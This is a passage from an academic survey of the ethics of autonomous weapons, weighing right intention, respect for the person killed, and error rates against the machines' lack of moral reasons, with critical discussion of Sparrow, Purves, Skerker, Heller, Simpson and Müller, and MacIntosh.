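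Step 6 is the weak point, because the 2015 paper claims only a pro tanto reason against the weapons. Correcting step 6 weakens step 7 to the claim that there is a strong reason against the ideal war, which does not contradict step 4.

We can use the racist soldier to test whether the paper's reason applies at all to a war in which nobody can die. In the ideal war, he would destroy empty machines by remote control because he hates the race of the people who built them. His attitude would be as ugly as before, but the case for removing him would be much weaker than it was at the bridge. We would expect this if the original objection to him was about killing people.

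To make his example relevant, Madock would have to put a person in the zone. Suppose an enemy general insists on riding in one of his own machines, and an autonomous weapon kills him. The general is a legitimate target, and his death is necessary to win. Purves and colleagues would say that the weapon's lack of moral reasons makes this killing in some way worse than the same killing by a decent soldier, and Wood would disagree. Neither view leads to a contradiction, so the reductio cannot settle the dispute.

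Conversely, Madock argues that removing all the autonomous weapons from an ordinary war would not make that war permissible, so he doubts that the technology makes the moral difference. He thinks the ability to act for reasons is at best indirectly related to justice in war, and that what matters most is how much people suffer. His example supports the view that suffering matters more than the machines' lack of reasons, but it doesn't show that the lack of reasons matters only indirectly, because something can matter little and still matter for its own sake.

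Madock does not recommend autonomous weapons. He wants other philosophers to look harder for whatever makes it wrong to deploy them. He also allows that one could read his argument as a case for always having a human decision-maker behind their lethal use, who might have the moral reasons the machine lacks.

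## Right intention and respect for the person killed

The cases of the racist and the sociopathic soldier suggest that people care about a killer's reasons, but they do not explain why those reasons should matter to the person killed. A tank crew that is a legitimate target will die whether the attacker is conscientious, bored or a machine. Christian writers on war held that anyone who uses force needs a right intention. More recently, some philosophers have argued that a killer owes even an enemy soldier a kind of respect, and that a machine cannot show this respect.

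### Augustine and Aquinas on the soldier's will

In about 418, Augustine wrote to Boniface, a Roman commander in Africa, assuring him that a soldier could please God. He told Boniface to fight for the sake of peace, kill from necessity rather than desire, and show mercy to captives. In an earlier work, *Against Faustus*, Augustine had written that the evil of war lay mainly in such things as the love of violence, cruelty and the lust for power, rather than in the deaths of people who would die soon anyway.

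In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas listed right intention as one of three conditions of a just war, along with a ruler's authority and a just cause. He thought a wicked intention made a war unlawful even if the other two conditions were met. A king whose neighbour keeps raiding his villages has a just cause for war, but he fights wrongly if his aim is to take the neighbour's silver mines.

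This condition concerns the people who decide to wage war. Aquinas extends it to individual killings in his discussion of self-defence. He writes that a soldier fighting the enemy may intend to kill for the public good, but sins if private animosity moves him. In a passage quoted by Skerker and colleagues, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) draw on this tradition and read Augustine as requiring soldiers themselves to act for the right reasons.

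However, Augustine and Aquinas mostly describe motives that a soldier must not have. If a soldier only has to be free of hatred and greed, an autonomous weapon meets the standard more easily than any person. Right intention rules out the weapon only if it also requires that whoever kills does so for the reasons that justify the killing. That requirement would also condemn a lot of ordinary soldiering. A gunner may fire because his sergeant told him to, or because he would be ashamed to let his friends down, without considering whether the war is just. It is hard to believe that he wrongs the enemy each time he does so.

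### Whether intention settles what a soldier may do

In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may follow orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. To find the answer, the pilot needs to look at the facts about the factory, the hospital and the war rather than at his own intentions.

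Scanlon takes a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). An attack that will kill civilians is permissible only if it can be expected to bring a military advantage that justifies their deaths. Terror bombing is therefore wrong if there is no factory, but if the factory is important enough, a pilot who relishes the children's deaths does something permissible for a terrible reason. Scanlon still thinks intentions help predict what people will do, and this pilot would presumably come back if his bombs missed the hospital. Scanlon also allows that an act's meaning sometimes affects whether it is permissible, for instance when an employer rejects someone because of their race.

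Thomson and Scanlon were arguing against the doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It sometimes allows an attacker to cause deaths that he foresees but does not intend, and forbids him to cause the same deaths as an end or a means. It is hard to apply because people can describe their intentions in more than one way. In *War and Massacre*, published in 1972 during the Vietnam War, Nagel considers an air attack on a village of a hundred people, about twenty of them guerrillas. The commander can say that he intended only to destroy the area where the guerrillas were, and that the villagers' deaths were a side effect, but Nagel thinks he clearly slaughtered the villagers.

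If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a machine's lack of intentions does not make any of its attacks impermissible. An officer considering an attack on a factory would have to ask whether destroying it justifies the bombing and what the attacker will do if the first bombs miss. A human pilot's response to a miss would depend partly on motives, but the officer would have to rely on tests to predict a machine's response.

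Purves, Jenkins and Strawser place the philosopher Thomas Hurka between Thomson and the traditional view. For Hurka, a soldier's intention matters in a secondary way, since a good intention can count in favour of an act without deciding whether the act is permissible. This is weaker than the *pro tanto* reason that the 2015 paper needs, because a machine's killing would lack a point in its favour without thereby having a point against it. An army loses something by sending the machine only if the soldier it would otherwise have sent would have had a good intention, rather than, for example, firing out of habit.

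### Why the law leaves motive out

Lawyers distinguish intention from motive. A gunner who deliberately shells a market full of civilians commits a war crime whether he does it out of hatred or for money, and a lawful attack on a barracks does not become a crime because the gunner hates everyone inside. Under the law of armed conflict, his guilt depends on what he was trying to hit and what he knew, and hardly ever on why he was willing to fire.

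The law of war does not require soldiers to kill for the right motives, partly because motives are hard to prove. Investigators can often work out a gunner's target from his orders, his map and where the shells fell, but they have no comparable way to discover whether he fired from duty or spite. Both sides also usually believe they are in the right. If soldiers could lawfully kill only for the reasons that justify their war, each side could treat its prisoners as murderers, and fewer people would dare to surrender. The law also exists largely to protect people from what soldiers do to them, and a prisoner is protected from hunger even if his guard feeds him only for fear of a court martial.

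Some rules do refer to a purpose. The First Additional Protocol forbids acts of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and an act is genocide only if it is intended to destroy a group. If an army used autonomous weapons for either purpose, prosecutors would look for that purpose in the people who deployed the weapons.

The law's disregard for motive doesn't prove that motives are morally irrelevant, since the law also permits ingratitude, which can be a moral failing. But the law has good reasons to ignore motive, and anyone who thinks a lawful killing wrongs its victim because of the killer's motives has to explain what the victim is owed.

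### Nagel on hostility between persons

Nagel offers such an explanation. He argues against the idea that any tactic is acceptable if it saves enough lives, and he traces the limits on war to how people should treat each other in any conflict. "Hostility is a personal relation," he writes, and it has to suit its target. Someone who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he may not mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres, because neither has anything to do with the quarrel.

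In war, this principle limits whom soldiers may attack. A gun crew may shoot a man who is throwing grenades at their position, because they are responding to what he is doing. They may not shoot his wife and children to distract him, even if that would let them capture him alive. The principle also limits how soldiers may attack. Nagel thinks flamethrowers and napalm are atrocities because they burn and disfigure far more than stopping a soldier requires, and so "attack the men, not the soldiers".

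Nagel adds that an attack should express an attitude towards the victim, who should be able to recognise that it is directed at him. Otherwise it becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". As a rough test, he asks whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier can tell the man he bayonets that one of them has to die, but nobody could have justified the bombing of Hiroshima to its people by saying that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

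These passages contain two demands, that something about the victim must justify the attack and that the attacker must have a certain attitude to the victim. Skerker and colleagues think Nagel was mainly concerned with the first, and that a sophisticated autonomous weapon could meet it by attacking only people who have chosen to fight. Such a weapon could hardly meet the second, unless the attitude of the person who sent it is enough.

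But much human killing also fails to meet the second demand. In a footnote, Nagel wonders whether modern war is too impersonal and too large to be an acceptable form of hostility. If so, he says, his position would in practice imply pacifism, a conclusion he does not pursue. In a later passage on drones, quoted by e-flux, he suspects that many people find them repellent because the killing is so personal. People are more easily resigned to artillery that kills large numbers of anonymous people. If he is right, public revulsion is a poor guide to whether killing with a given weapon treats the victim as a person, because revulsion can be strongest where the attacker has singled out one individual.

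### The exchange of 2016

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow uses Nagel's principle to argue against autonomous weapons. An attacker who asks whether someone is a civilian admits that this person may have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges their humanity. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, nobody does this, and "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die.

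Sparrow then raised a serious difficulty for his own argument. Unless the machine is a moral agent, one could equally say that the officer who launches it does the killing, and that the interpersonal relation holds between the officer and the victims. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates a thousand kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, the victim's identity is not even settled. If these weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would not be. Sparrow noted that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

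Jenkins and Purves pressed the difficulty in a reply published the same year, also called *Robots and respect*. They described the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones as "illusory". They also suggested that if an army may send soldiers, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, then sending the machines would be consistent with respect. Nagel had objected to armies that attack their enemies through the lives of civilians, and a weapon that never harmed civilians could not be used that way.

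*Robots and respect* dismisses, in a note, worries about whether machines understand what they do. It points out that machines can outperform people with or without understanding, as Watson and AlphaGo did when they beat human champions at a television quiz and at the board game Go. That is a good answer to someone who expects a machine to make mistakes, but it does not answer Sparrow. If respect requires somebody to recognise the victim as a person, a machine cannot meet that requirement just by performing well.

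Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. Dige's *Explaining the Principle of Mala in Se* (2022) lists land mines and campaigns of mass rape as traditional examples, and reports that some philosophers reduce the category to breaches of discrimination and proportionality. Sparrow rejects this reduction because soldiers can lay mines around a base, behind a fence with warning signs, where no civilian is likely to step on them. He also argues that the category would be unnecessary if it only repeated the other two principles. He adds in a note that using an evil weapon would be a moral tragedy even if it saved lives.

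According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow replies that it is a mistake to consider only the civilians whom autonomous weapons would spare, because these weapons fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people they attack and add to the horror of war. Skerker and colleagues are not convinced, because an autonomous weapon can kill with the same bullet that a soldier would have fired, whereas poison gas, napalm and starvation cause gratuitous suffering.

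Sparrow also argues that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, yet armies treat it as a crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. He infers from surveys that most people regard killing by robots as similarly contemptuous, like exterminating vermin. In a 2013 American survey, 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In a 2021 international survey for Human Rights Watch, 61% opposed them, and about two-thirds of those opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill.

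Conventions give people reasons. An army that can bury enemy dead in the way their religion prescribes should extend that small courtesy, even if its own soldiers see no point in it. But if the enemy thought it degrading to be killed by a woman, the army would not have to keep its women out of combat, because nobody should defer to that belief. The respondents in these surveys thought there was something wrong with letting machines kill, and were probably not reporting a custom. If philosophers cannot find what is wrong with it, a ban based on the surveys would enforce a feeling that may have no good basis. Sparrow himself allows that people may get used to the weapons.

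### Did soldiers give up their rights only to other people?

Four years after the exchange, Purves and Jenkins joined the military ethicist Michael Skerker in an attempt to rescue part of Sparrow's objection. Skerker and colleagues start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they obey the rules. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

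1. A soldier may attack an enemy soldier without wronging him because the enemy has given up his right not to be attacked.
2. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot have duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of a human life.
4. An officer cannot pass on permission to kill to something that could not hold it.
5. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to select and kill enemy soldiers violates their rights.

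If this is right, a machine that attacked only uniformed soldiers during a battle would still have no legitimate targets. A soldier wounded by the machine could reasonably resent the officer who sent it, although he would have no grounds for resentment if another soldier had wounded him.

Skerker and colleagues say that we can *model* soldiers as giving up the right, although soldiers sign nothing to that effect when they enlist. They compare soldiers to a tourist whom a foreign country's police lawfully stop. The police do her no wrong, even though she never agreed to obey them. She has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and those institutions could not work if everyone insisted on all their rights. Soldiers likewise have a duty not to obstruct foreign armies that protect their own people, and they gain permission to fight in return. Skerker and colleagues discuss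 volunteers and set aside the more complicated case of conscripts.

An agreement that nobody made can bind people only if they have good reason to accept its terms. Suppose soldiers had to choose the terms before knowing which side they would be on. They could allow the enemy to attack them only with weapons that people aim, or with autonomous weapons as well. If autonomous weapons were much better at noticing a surrender, many soldiers might allow them. Others might prefer an enemy who could take pity on them. Skerker and colleagues justify the agreement by duty to institutions and mutual benefit, which do not obviously rule out either choice.

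They would reply that the first group is asking for something impossible, since a person can't give up a right to a machine any more than to a toaster. But soldiers could instead give the enemy officer permission to attack them using a machine. Skerker and colleagues reject this because they think the machine, not the officer, would be choosing the target. They compare the officer to an accountant who sends a client's papers to another firm without asking. The client has a real complaint, because strangers have seen her papers. But she would probably have been pleased if the accountant had run them through software that found every error.

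Skerker and colleagues concede that a simple weapon is only the means by which an officer kills, so their argument does not cover it. Nor would it cover a machine with full moral understanding, to which soldiers could give up their rights. It applies only to a weapon that is enough of an agent to take over the choice of target but not enough of one to have duties. Robillard had already complained that such a weapon is a strange hybrid. They reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with those who design them. Otherwise a retired engineer would be a legitimate target because of an aircraft he worked on thirty years earlier. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the engineers, but it does not rule out that the officer is the killer.

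They claim less for their argument than its conclusion suggests. They want to explain why so many people find these weapons grotesque, and they don't expect to convince sceptics. They admit that one of the three finds being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist. States could also make the agreement real by adopting the treaty that the Red Cross wants, which would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. A soldier attacked by such a weapon could then point to a promise that the enemy had broken.

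### Heller on the idealised human killer

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller attacks all arguments from respect. He objects that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he means to do, and that no such soldier exists. If killing is respectful only when the killer feels its gravity, most killing in battle is not respectful, because people in a firefight mainly want to survive.

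Heller thinks distance makes matters worse. He cites studies in which drone crews had lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, and quotes one drone pilot who compared the work to a video game. The remark that killing people is like squashing an ant, which he attributes to another drone pilot, came from Steven Green, an infantry private who later murdered an Iraqi family. Green was describing how it felt to shoot a man at a checkpoint, according to Andrew Tilghman, who interviewed him in Iraq in 2006 for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. The correction supports Heller's case against the idealised soldier, but not his point about distance.

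Heller also argues that the objections apply to weapons and tactics that armed forces have used for decades. The Red Cross had worried that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when. The same is true of anyone who fires the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War waited on the seabed, told Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound, and fired a torpedo at them. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone. Heller says the people below are as nameless and faceless to a bomber crew at 25,000 feet as they would be to a machine.

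He also argues that people who die in a long-range attack can't tell whether a person or a machine fired the missile. This is a good reply to the claim that being killed by a machine feels worse, but someone can be wronged without knowing it, as when a colleague slanders him behind his back.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics need only claim that even a flawed human being can understand what it means to kill someone, while a machine cannot. They object to a machine taking over a judgment that people used to make. They argue that the torpedo and the CAPTOR did this only very narrowly, whereas the systems that worry critics will choose targets by much broader criteria. And a gunner laying down a barrage at least knows that he may be killing people.

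The point about the ideal soldier is fair. Someone can value a capacity for moral understanding while admitting that soldiers often fail to use it. The example of the gunner supports their case less well, because the officer who launches an autonomous weapon also knows that it will kill people. Their own evidence also shows how little a human role can amount to. They cite an account of American targeting in which one person could approve eighty suggested targets in an hour, in a rapid series of "Accept, Accept, Accept". In an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argued that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as those they kill. The official who approves eighty targets an hour fits that description, even though a person decides on every attack.

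Schwarz and Renic's criticism about accuracy is stronger. Heller argued that machines can recognise uniforms as well as people can, relying partly on a company's claim that its software sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy. He also used a promotional video about a scanner for places like shopping centres to show that machines can spot guns. Neither source is evidence of how well machines would do these tasks on a battlefield. But good tests could answer this criticism, and the objection from respect would then have to succeed without it.

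Heller considers compassion irrelevant to whether a soldier complies with the law. Schwarz and Renic accuse him of separating the letter of the law from its ethos, since its drafters wrote it for human beings, with their capacities and limits in mind. They are right about the drafters, who had only human soldiers to write for. But it does not follow that the law protects people less when something without compassion obeys it.

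### Artillery, mines and orders that leave the target open

The requirement of right intention does not distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery. If it forbids only hatred and greed, neither a machine nor a shell violates it. If it requires someone to have a good reason for the attack, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to stop tanks crossing an empty desert can have one, just as a battery commander can. The requirement rules out autonomous weapons only if whatever selects the individual victim must have the right intention. It would then also rule out the Mark 46 torpedo, which has selected submarines for sixty years without having any intentions.

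Nagel requires that something about the victim justify the attack. An autonomous weapon that fires only at people who are fighting meets this requirement better than a barrage, which kills the cook along with the machine-gunner, and much better than an ordinary mine, which anyone can step on. Nagel also requires an attitude towards the victim. The autonomous weapon itself has no such attitude, but neither does a shell or a mine's fuse. If the requirement applies instead to the people responsible for the weapon, all three weapons can meet it.

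Skerker and colleagues distinguish the autonomous weapon from an artillery shell, but their distinction assumes that the weapon takes the choice of target away from the officer. It also relies on an agreement whose terms are open to dispute.

A narrower objection remains, about the commander who let his weapon decide whom to attack in a city. It killed a woman who was directing mortar fire from a balcony, with two children in the room behind her. Nagel's test is what the commander could say to her. Gunners who shell a trench can tell the men in it, "You were firing on our comrades." Soldiers who lay mines behind a fence have decided in advance that anyone who cuts through it to attack the base may be killed. This commander can check the weapon's records and tell the woman that she was directing mortars, which is true and may be enough to justify killing her. But he cannot tell her that anyone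 considered whether it was enough, given the children. A soldier watching the balcony could have considered that, though he might have fired without doing so.

The objection is to the order rather than the weapon, so it also applies to some human attacks. A commander who shells a village without asking who lives there has considered his victims even less, and Nagel condemned such attacks in the Vietnam War. The objection does not apply to artillery or fenced minefields when someone has already decided that the people in a certain place may be attacked. An autonomous weapon can attack one carefully selected person without anyone having decided that this person may be attacked, and the more capable the weapon is, the more tempting it will be to skip that decision.

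## Weighing fewer wrongful killings against missing moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that fewer mistakes could outweigh a machine's lack of moral reasons, but they do not say how many fewer would be enough. Danaher illustrates the trade-off with an imagined soldier who picks a wrongful target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. He reports on Philosophical Disquisitions that critics of the 2015 argument would send the machine, and that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede this objection has some force. He adds that the critics' case is stronger given how morally imperfect many people are.

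### How bad would an attack without moral reasons have to be?

Let L be the badness of one wrongful targeting, and c the badness of one attack made without moral reasons. Some soldiers attack for bad reasons, such as hatred. Let p be their share, and d the badness of one attack made for such reasons. If the other soldiers all act for good reasons, an average attack by a soldier has a badness of 0.20L + pd, and an average attack by the machine has a badness of 0.05L + c. The machine is preferable if its total is lower, which is the case when

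c < 0.15L + pd

An autonomous weapon is preferable to a human soldier if, per attack, its acting without moral reasons is less bad than the wrongful targeting it prevents and the bad motives it replaces.

Suppose L is 100. If no soldier has bad motives, c must be below 15 for the weapon to be preferable. Anyone who still prefers the soldier must think that seven attacks without moral reasons, even on legitimate targets, are worse than one wrongful targeting. If one soldier in ten fires out of hatred, and each such attack has a badness of 20, then pd is 2 and the limit on c rises from 15 to 17. Unless bad motives are very common or very bad, they matter much less than the difference in accuracy.

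That difference could be far smaller than Danaher imagines. If the soldier picked a wrongful target 6% of the time, the machine would be preferable only if c were below 1. Nobody knows the real figures, and the comparison also depends on which soldier the army would otherwise send. The army might give her better sensors, or software that checks each target before she fires. If this cut her errors to 8%, c would have to be below 3.

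On the other hand, the formula overstates how often soldiers have good motives, because it counts everyone without bad motives as having good ones. Many soldiers fire from habit, or because a sergeant told them to. If half of all soldiers' attacks lack moral reasons in this way, those attacks have the same fault as the machine's, and sending the machine adds only half of c to the average attack. If no soldiers have bad motives, the limit on c then doubles from 15 to 30.

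An army can estimate error rates by testing, but no test measures c. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that the burden of proof should fall differently on different issues, which seems sensible here. Those who want to use a weapon should have to show how often it errs, since they can test it, and those who object to its lack of reasons should have to say roughly how bad that lack is. The 2015 paper calls the reason against autonomous weapons strong, but a strong reason could still be worth less than 15 on this scale.

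### If machines attack more often

Danaher's soldiers commit 20 wrongful targetings in 100 attacks. His machines commit 20 in 400 attacks and 25 in 500. If an army uses the machines more than four times as often as it would have used soldiers, they will cause more wrongful targetings in total, even though each attack is only a quarter as likely to go wrong.

Counting the machines' lack of moral reasons lowers that threshold. Suppose c is 5, well below the limit of 15. Each attack by a machine then has a badness of 10, compared with 20 for an attack by a soldier who has no bad motives. The machines are worse overall if they attack more than twice as often as soldiers.

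Autonomous weapons could easily make people more willing to fight. A commander who would cancel a raid that might cost ten of his soldiers may order it if he can lose only ten machines, and a government may start a war for the same reason. Dombrovszki, borrowing from Strawser's defense of drones, replies that gunpowder, steel and steam, and nuclear weapons also gave some armies a sudden advantage, so anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on this ground should object to nearly every new military technology. In an article for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen adds that nobody has shown how much the temptation to fight grows when wars become safer. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, is more hopeful and argues that states could use the weapons as an alternative to war.

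Dombrovszki's reply shows that autonomous weapons are not unusual in tempting people to fight, but not that they would kill fewer people wrongfully. For someone living under the weapons' flight path, the number of attacks matters as much as the error rate. The extra attacks might still be justified if, for example, they stopped an invasion that soldiers could not have stopped. The formula leaves out what an attack achieves. This makes no difference when soldier and machine would carry out the same attacks, but it matters when the machine would carry out more.

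### Why some philosophers reject the sums

However small c is, these sums imply that enough correct attacks by machines would be as bad as killing an innocent person. If c is 0.1, a thousand such attacks would be enough. Many philosophers who are not consequentialists doubt that minor complaints from a thousand people can together be as bad as a death.

They may also deny that preventing more harm can justify violating a moral prohibition. For example, a soldier may not shoot a prisoner even if that would stop someone else from shooting two. If Skerker and colleagues are right that an autonomous weapon violates the rights of the soldiers it attacks, an army cannot make up for this by killing fewer civilians. This argument cannot defend the 2015 paper's objection, because the paper allows that fewer mistakes could outweigh that objection.

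Refusing to add up complaints across people does not automatically favour the soldier, because one could compare individual complaints instead. An enemy machine-gunner killed by an autonomous weapon might complain that a person should have made the decision, but he was a legitimate target and a person would also have been permitted to kill him. A farmer killed by a soldier's mistake seems to have a much stronger complaint, because nobody was permitted to attack him. This holds however many people have each complaint.

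Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on the total number of lives saved, since just war theory does not let an army victimise some people merely because others would gain more. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 deaths. The second policy saves nine more lives, but the million people whose risk it raises can reasonably object. Lenman concludes that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the safety of each person affected.

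Simpson and Müller consider the objection that autonomous weapons break this rule, because an army that uses them keeps its own soldiers safe while exposing enemy civilians to a new danger they have not agreed to. They compare this to the complaint that pedestrians might make in the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only Toads had cars. They reply that the civilians are already in a war, so the danger should be compared with what they would face from a human army, not with peacetime. Villagers below a new dam risk its collapse, but they are still better off if natural floods would have drowned more of them. If the weapons remove the risk to soldiers and reduce the risk to civilians, everyone is safer, although the soldiers gain more.

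Simpson and Müller therefore require that autonomous weapons pose a lower risk of unjust death to civilians than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. A weapon that meets the required standard can still fail, as a bridge can. If a bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. In the same way, they think it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, if nobody could build a better one. They want governments to test and license the weapons rather than ban them.

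Danaher's machine cuts the risk in each attack by three quarters, so it meets the first condition if the army uses it in the same places and as often as it would have used soldiers. It fails if the army uses it more than four times as often, because the condition concerns the danger to the people who live there, and they are then in more danger even if each attack is more accurate.

A machine can also make civilians safer on average while putting some of them in greater danger. Suppose each of a thousand villagers has a 2% chance of being killed wrongly by soldiers, so that about 20 will die. A machine lowers the risk to 0.5% for the 990 who can hear its shouted warnings, but raises it to 30% for the ten who are deaf. Only about eight people will die, but the deaf villagers have the same objection as Lenman's million. Simpson and Müller discuss civilians as a single group. But the principle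 they take from Lenman protects each person, so it seems to require the army to correct the fault or keep the machine out of the village.

Simpson and Müller's two conditions take no account of the machine's lack of moral reasons. They do consider that people may be so horrified by the idea of being killed by a robot that they would rather face a higher risk from human soldiers. They expect this horror to fade, as reluctance to use self-checkout tills did. They may be right, but people also get used to things that are wrong. Simpson and Müller do not claim that a weapon meeting both conditions would be permissible all things considered.

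### Bad motives and soldiers' lives

In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, Garry Young defends autonomous weapons on the same ground that the 2015 paper uses against them. He argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not.

If soldier and machine are equally accurate, the machine is preferable under the formula when c is less than pd. Suppose an attack made out of hatred is ten times as bad as one made without moral reasons. The machine is then preferable if more than one in ten attacks by soldiers comes from hatred, but the soldiers are preferable if only one in a hundred does. Young therefore needs bad reasons to be fairly common among soldiers, or very much worse than having none, rather than merely possible.

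Young thinks that reasons for acting, taken alone, justify a preference for human troops only if the troops are ideal. For ideal troops, p in the formula is zero, and any c above zero favours them if they are as accurate as the machine. But he adds that even this preference is open to the objection that sending machines preserves human life.

Strawser gave an argument of this kind in 2010, five years before he helped write the case against autonomous weapons. His *principle of unnecessary risk* is roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death unless this helps achieve a good goal in a way that safer means could not. He used it to defend remote-controlled drones, arguing that if a drone can do the work of a piloted aircraft in a just operation without a significant loss of capability, the army ought to send the drone. According to the Blog of the APA, Strawser thought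 at the time that objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle. In a note to the 2015 paper, however, he and his co-authors acknowledge a parallel argument for a duty to use autonomous weapons and call such arguments compelling.

How much the principle adds depends on whom the machine replaces. The limit on c rises by 2 if the machine replaces infantry who lose one soldier in every fifty attacks and that death also has a badness of 100, but it hardly changes if the machine replaces a pilot who controls a drone from a base in Nevada. The principle also applies only to just operations, although an army fighting an unjust war would want to protect its troops just as much.

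Riesen extends Strawser's principle to cover psychological and moral risk. Even the pilot in Nevada may suffer from depression or post-traumatic stress, and may be to blame for a wrongful killing. Riesen thinks this gives armies a strong reason to use autonomous weapons, even if they follow the laws of war only as well as human-controlled ones do. He argues that blame is worse when it is concentrated, just as it is worse for one person to suffer a hundred units of pain than for a hundred people to suffer one each. If an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, the blame may fall on many engineers, testers and officials instead of on one young soldier.

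He accepts that sharing the blame might make drone pilots less careful, but says it would not affect how a machine behaves. It could still affect the engineers, because someone who expects to bear a hundredth of the blame for a fault may not look very hard for it.

Riesen also argues that a machine can take the risks of using non-lethal force because it is expendable. He cites the engineer John Canning's idea for a machine that targets weapons instead of people, so that a civilian who kept a gun for protection would lose only the gun. If such a machine worked, the 2015 objection would hardly apply to it, because it would not be deciding whom to kill.

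A weapon might act for bad reasons if its behaviour directly expresses the reasons of the commander who sends it. Young denies that this possibility is a reason to prefer ordinary or even ideal troops. Soldiers also carry out the orders of hateful commanders, so the problem is not unique to machines, although a soldier can refuse such orders.

### Refusal, mercy and cases that nobody tested

Danaher's 5% makes sense only for a machine with lawful orders. If a commander gives it a description of unarmed villagers as its targets, it may find them without error, and every attack will be wrongful. Soldiers sometimes obey such orders too, but a commander cannot be sure that they will. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a similar problem on a larger scale. Some philosophers hope to make unjust wars rarer by encouraging soldiers to refuse to fight in them, and refusal would be harder to rely on if a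 few people controlled an army of machines.

Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, and each wrongful one kills one person. Danaher's soldiers would kill 2,000 people wrongly and his machines 500, so the machines' accuracy would save 1,500 lives. Now suppose a commander once orders a massacre of 400 people, which the soldiers would have an even chance of refusing and the machines would certainly carry out. On average, using the machines would cause 200 more deaths from that order. It would take eight such orders to cancel the advantage of their accuracy. If the soldiers' error rate were 6%, however, the machines' accuracy would save only 100 lives, and one such order would cancel the advantage.

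Engineers could program a machine to block unlawful orders, as Arkin proposes. This would help against a rogue officer, but a government that wanted a massacre could order the engineers to remove the block, which would be easier than getting thousands of soldiers to set aside their objections.

The rate of wrongful targeting does not measure mercy, because a merciful soldier spares people she is permitted to kill. *Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh 2021) discusses whether someone should always have a last chance to reconsider. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell thinks so, and MacIntosh compares that chance to the final telephone call to a governor who can stay an execution. He also considers the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that someone who plans to kill because justice seems to demand it may find that she cannot do it, and conclude that justice calls for mercy instead. She would not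 have discovered this if she had sent a machine.

MacIntosh replies that people sometimes judge better in advance than in the confusion of battle. A commander has good reason to reconsider if she learns that far more people will die than she expected. But if she knew from the start that pity would tempt her to call off the weapon, her pity is not new information. He adds that she can learn from the killing afterwards by studying film of it or talking to witnesses.

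Learning afterwards may help the next person the weapon targets, but it comes too late for the one who has died. A commander can predict that she will feel pity, but she may not be able to predict what will prompt it. She might know that the sentry is a legitimate target without knowing that he is a boy crying at his post. But mercy can also endanger a soldier's comrades, because a spotter she spares today may direct mortar fire at them tomorrow.

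MacIntosh thinks "meaningful moral control" matters, not human control. He says we would choose a good robot that would not kill an undeserving person over a bad person who would. That is surely true if we know that the robot is good, but an army may know only that the robot did well in tests. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, notes that even the designers of learning systems often find it difficult to predict what those systems will do.

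Suppose the machine errs 5% of the time in conditions like those it was tested in and 80% of the time in new ones, while the soldier errs 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. The machine is more accurate overall as long as less than about 23% of attacks take place in new conditions. An army might stay below that figure by using the machine only in conditions like those of its tests, but officers would have to notice when conditions changed. Simpson and Müller would blame the officers if they used the machine outside its limits.

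Machines that run the same software can also fail at the same time. A fleet might make no mistakes for months and then, after a faulty update, attack every bus in a province in one night.

If machines kill more people because they obey unlawful orders or fail in untested conditions, those deaths are wrongful killings and count toward L, not c. People whom a soldier would have spared out of mercy should be counted separately. c then measures only what is bad about a correct attack made without moral reasons, when nobody dies who would otherwise have lived.

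### Landmines and driverless cars

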